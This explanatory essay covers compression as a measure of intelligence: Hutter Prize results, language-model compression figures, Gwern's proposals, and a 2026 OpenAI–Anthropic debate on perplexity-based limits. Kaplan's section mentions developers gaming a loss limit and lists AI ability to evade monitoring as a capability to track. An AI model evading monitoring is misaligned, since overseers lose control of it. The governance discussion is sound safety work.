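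Shannon's lower estimate for English, 0.6 bits per character, would put the compressed size of enwik9 at 75 MB. Hutter uses this figure as a guess at what people could achieve. The guess is rough because Shannon was estimating the entropy of ordinary English, and a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and markup.

### Large language models on the same gigabyte

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues compressed enwik9 with language models and reported each result with and without counting the model's size, at two bytes per parameter.

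| Compressor | Size without the model | Size with the model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, a stronger general-purpose program | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, ranks first in the middle column but last in the right-hand column, which includes the model's size. The small transformer ranks first in the right-hand column, but it had an advantage on the first tenth of the file because Delétang and colleagues had trained it on that part.

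The reversal depends on the file's length. If the rates stayed the same on more text, Llama 2 would overtake gzip at about 60 GB, and Chinchilla would overtake the small transformer at about 1.6 TB. Chinchilla would need about 20 TB to overtake Llama 2, because it is 126 GB larger and its compressed file is smaller by only 0.6% of the original text. On enwik9, Chinchilla's compressed text takes 83 MB, about 28 MB less than the Hutter Prize record. An entry with the same compression rate could win only if everything else in it fitted into less than 28 MB, and Chinchilla's parameters alone take 140 GB.

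### Gwern's break-even calculation

The writer Gwern, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, applies the same reasoning to still larger models. Suppose one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits for every byte of text:

- The extra terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits.
- Dividing by 0.01 gives a break-even size of 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 800 TB of text.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) puts the training data of Qwen2.5, a Chinese series of open models, at about 18 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is a little over 70 TB, less than a tenth of the break-even size. On enwik9, the saving would be only 10 million bits, enough to offset a 1.25 MB increase in model size.

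Gwern considers the contest's rule theoretically sound but thinks it has made the contest irrelevant. Modern AI improves mainly through very large models and training sets, while a test on one gigabyte favors tiny programs. He says the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research in twenty years, apart from giving researchers some convenient test files.

Hutter's partial answer is that an entrant can avoid sending a network's weights by using a prequential code, which trains the network during compression. In 2021, a transformer with 56 million parameters trained this way compressed enwik9 better than cmix, then the strongest conventional compressor, but it was too slow for the prize. At two bytes each, its weights would have taken 112 MB, more than the entire current record entry.

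The contest therefore excludes large networks through its limits on computing as well as by counting model size. Relaxing those limits would still not satisfy Gwern, because an untrained network would have to learn English, and everything else it uses, from a single gigabyte of data. A model already trained on much of the web could use that knowledge in the contest only if its size were counted.

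Hutter has reasons for leaving out a separate test set. A network trained on the whole internet has probably already seen any public text a tester might choose. Even if the tester keeps the test set secret, some doubt about leaks remains, and copies of the same passage can end up in both the training and the test data. A learner that predicts each item before training on it gains nothing by just storing earlier items. To save computation, it can retrain only when the data have doubled, after 1, 2, 4, 8 items and so on. If each round makes one pass over the data, all the training together takes at most about twice as much computation as the last round.

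### Predicting text that does not exist yet

Gwern wants to prevent memorisation in another way, by testing models on text written after they are submitted. Entrants would train models of any size on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and submit them frozen. The organisers would then run the models on later edits, perhaps every month, with a fixed compute budget. The models would have to predict which articles grow and which facts go out of date, as well as how people write.

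Gwern would also give every entrant the current champion's predictions, interleaved with the actual text. An entrant could match the champion by copying those predictions, so it would score only for the additional bits it saved, however large its model. Researchers could then build on each other's computation instead of relearning the same regularities.

This defends well against stored answers, but it gives up some advantages of the original contest. Anyone can check a Hutter Prize entry by comparing two files, and results from 2019 and 2024 are directly comparable. Under Gwern's scheme, the text and the champion keep changing, so 1,000 bits may be easier or harder to save in one year than in another. He would also filter out vandalism and edit wars, so someone would have to decide what counts as noise. The score would measure how much an entrant adds to existing predictions, so a very capable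 model could score low if the champion were already as good.

### Do better compressors score better on benchmarks?

Gwern and Hutter disagree about what should count toward the compressed size in a compression test, but both assume that better prediction goes with greater ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested this assumption on about 30 public language models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recently collected text and compared this with its average scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning.

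The code length excludes the size of the models, so the result concerns prediction errors alone. The result also doesn't show that compression causes ability. Larger models trained on more and better data tend to improve at both, which would be enough to produce a strong correlation.

Yuan and colleagues later added the cost of running a model. They tested 56 open models on five collections of text and defined information capacity as

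(text bits per token − code bits per token + b) / log2(operations per token).

The constant b is negative (−24 for their mixed collection) and is chosen so that small and large models of the same series get nearly equal values. The first two terms give the number of bits that compression saves per token. Three of their models that need similar amounts of computation show what raises the measure. The compressed sizes are calculated from the two columns before them.

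| Model | Text per token (bits) | Code per token (bits) | Compressed size | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.84 | 2.822 | 8.59% | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.80 | 2.868 | 8.49% | 0.205 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.82 | 3.027 | 8.69% | 0.229 |

GLM-4-9B has the highest information capacity, although it compresses the text slightly less than the other two. It scores well because its tokens are longer, so it needs fewer steps to process a document. Yuan and colleagues found that information capacity correlates at more than 0.98 with the amount of text per token. That makes sense for a measure of efficiency, but it makes a high value weak evidence of good compression.

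Information capacity has some relation to benchmark scores. On tests of Chinese school knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0, Gemma-3-12B 61.1 and Qwen3-8B 83.4, and their information capacities on Chinese text ranked in the same order. On a programming benchmark, Gemma-3-12B scored 25.7, while three smaller models with much higher information capacities on code scored between 57 and 62. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English, the relation was much stronger when Yuan and colleagues measured compression on English text than on Chinese text or code.

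These comparisons cover few models and use scores from the developers' own reports. The results may mostly reflect how much Chinese or code each model saw in training. They do agree with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that the link between compression and ability weakens when the compressed text is unlike the task.

After pretraining a model on plain text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Contrary to the overall pattern, this generally makes the model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. The information capacity of Seed-OSS-36B, for example, fell from 0.176 to 0.160. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare models from before this further training.

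### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

The effect of reinforcement learning began to matter in practice in late 2026, when OpenAI proposed using compression to decide how fast AI should advance. The measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average code length, which is also the loss that pretraining minimises.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards. In his view, most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He suggested common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

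Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

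In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. A fall on one company's code may not reflect an equal improvement on other text, because it could also come from training data that resemble that code more closely.

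On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets out these drawbacks and his figures.

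The first is that pretraining loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with AECI, an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best compressor of the four, but o1 and o3 were more capable according to the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their models' loss values can't be compared directly, but the rates at which those values fall can be.

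Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the figure by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. This is a greater problem for a limit than for a contest. Contestants can get the small file they want only by compressing well, but a developer close to a limit would want a high loss, which is much easier to arrange. For example, the developer could leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on that code later.

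His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also wanted other measurements alongside loss, so they disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. The blogger thezvi (2026) took a similar position to Kaplan's in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calling perplexity a good candidate for one such metric.

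### When a compressor gives a predictor

The claim that compression amounts to intelligence has two steps, from compression to prediction and from prediction to intelligence. The first step is partly a matter of proof. Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor. For the reverse, Mazor and colleagues need a monotone compressor, meaning one that preserves dictionary order. Their construction has three steps:

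1. Generate random bits and decode the first codeword that appears. A text with a codeword of L bits then comes up with probability at least 2^−L, so the predictor's code length for that text is at most L.
2. To find the probability that a text begins with "th", use the fact that all such texts are next to each other in the dictionary. The random strings that produce them are therefore next to each other too. A binary search finds the first and the last, and the share of strings between them is the probability.
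3. Do the same for "the". Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of an e after "th".

Unless the strings are in the right order, those that lead to "th" could be scattered among all the others, and counting them could take far too long. Delétang and colleagues avoided the counting by deriving each probability from the growth of the compressed file. But files grow by whole bits, which can express only odds of 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on. If 60% of the symbols are 0 and 40% are 1, in random order, the true odds are 1.5 to 1. The best available odds, 2 to 1, waste 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols. Mazor and colleagues' method works with complete texts, so this error doesn't build up from symbol to symbol.

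The order of a text can make it hard to predict even when it is easy to compress. Suppose that each text consists of a scrambled number followed by the number itself, and that the scrambling, as in cryptography, is easy to do but hard to undo. A compressor can store just the number, and the decompressor can scramble it again. A predictor reads the scrambled version first, so it would have to undo the scrambling to predict the number. If the number came first, the same predictor could compute the scrambled version exactly.

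If one-way functions exist, the predictor's excess loss can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If no such functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, and an efficient program can generate the data, then any efficient compressor for that data can be turned into a nearly equally good predictor. The equivalence of compression and prediction therefore holds for compressors such as the language models above, but probably not for every compressor. It concerns average code length on one source, so it has no direct implications for benchmarks or behaviour.

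### From prediction to intelligence

The second step needs further premises, and Hutter provides some of them. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, he informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He writes that a formal definition needs two key concepts, compression and utility maximisation. Compression yields predictions, and decision theory explains how to use them to choose actions. By this account, a compressor is one part of an intelligent agent, and the contest tests only that part.

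How well a system performs depends on its goals, even when its predictions are perfect. A model trained on records of amateur chess games has to predict the players' typical mistakes to compress the records well. A program that always played the model's most probable move would therefore make those mistakes too. To play well, it would need the goal of winning and a way to compare moves by their consequences.

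It would also need to know the consequences of moves that amateurs hardly ever make. Such moves add almost nothing to the code length of the records, so a model could predict their results badly and still compress the games almost perfectly. An agent keeps encountering situations that are rare in its data, because its own choices change what it observes. Compressing existing data well helps an agent act well only if the data cover what the agent might do, or if the regularities it has found also hold elsewhere.

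Kaplan's figures count against equating intelligence with low loss on text, but they don't refute Hutter's broader view. Problem-solving ability can shorten the code if the test data includes problems and their answers. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible answers. A program that gives them all equal probability needs about 10 bits to encode the right one. A program that gives its own answer a probability of 90%, and is right that often, needs about 1.5 bits on average. That saves about 8.5 bits per problem, which is small next to the roughly 1,770 bits needed to encode a 2,000-character page at the Hutter Prize record rate. An ability that matters greatly to users can therefore have little effect on the average code length of ordinary text.

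The program must also have time to work on the problem before it predicts the answer, which perplexity tests usually don't allow. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, doesn't lower the model's perplexity. A model that needs a thousand steps to find an answer can't use them if it must give a probability immediately.

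Code length doesn't include the time and memory a program needs to run. Hutter points out that if the universe follows computable laws from a simple beginning, a program of a few kilobytes might reproduce enwik9 by simulating the universe and finding the file in it. That program would beat every other entry on code length alone, but nobody could run it, and few people would call it intelligent just because it is short.

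People who measure intelligence by compression account for computation in different ways. Hutter sets a time limit, Gwern would fix the computing budget for predictions but not for training, and Yuan and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of operations. Each choice favours different programs. One theoretical proposal adds one bit to the code length for every doubling of the running time, so the penalty for a program that takes 30 days is only 21 bits more than for one that takes a second. Hutter considers this far too little in practice, but the mathematics of compression doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.
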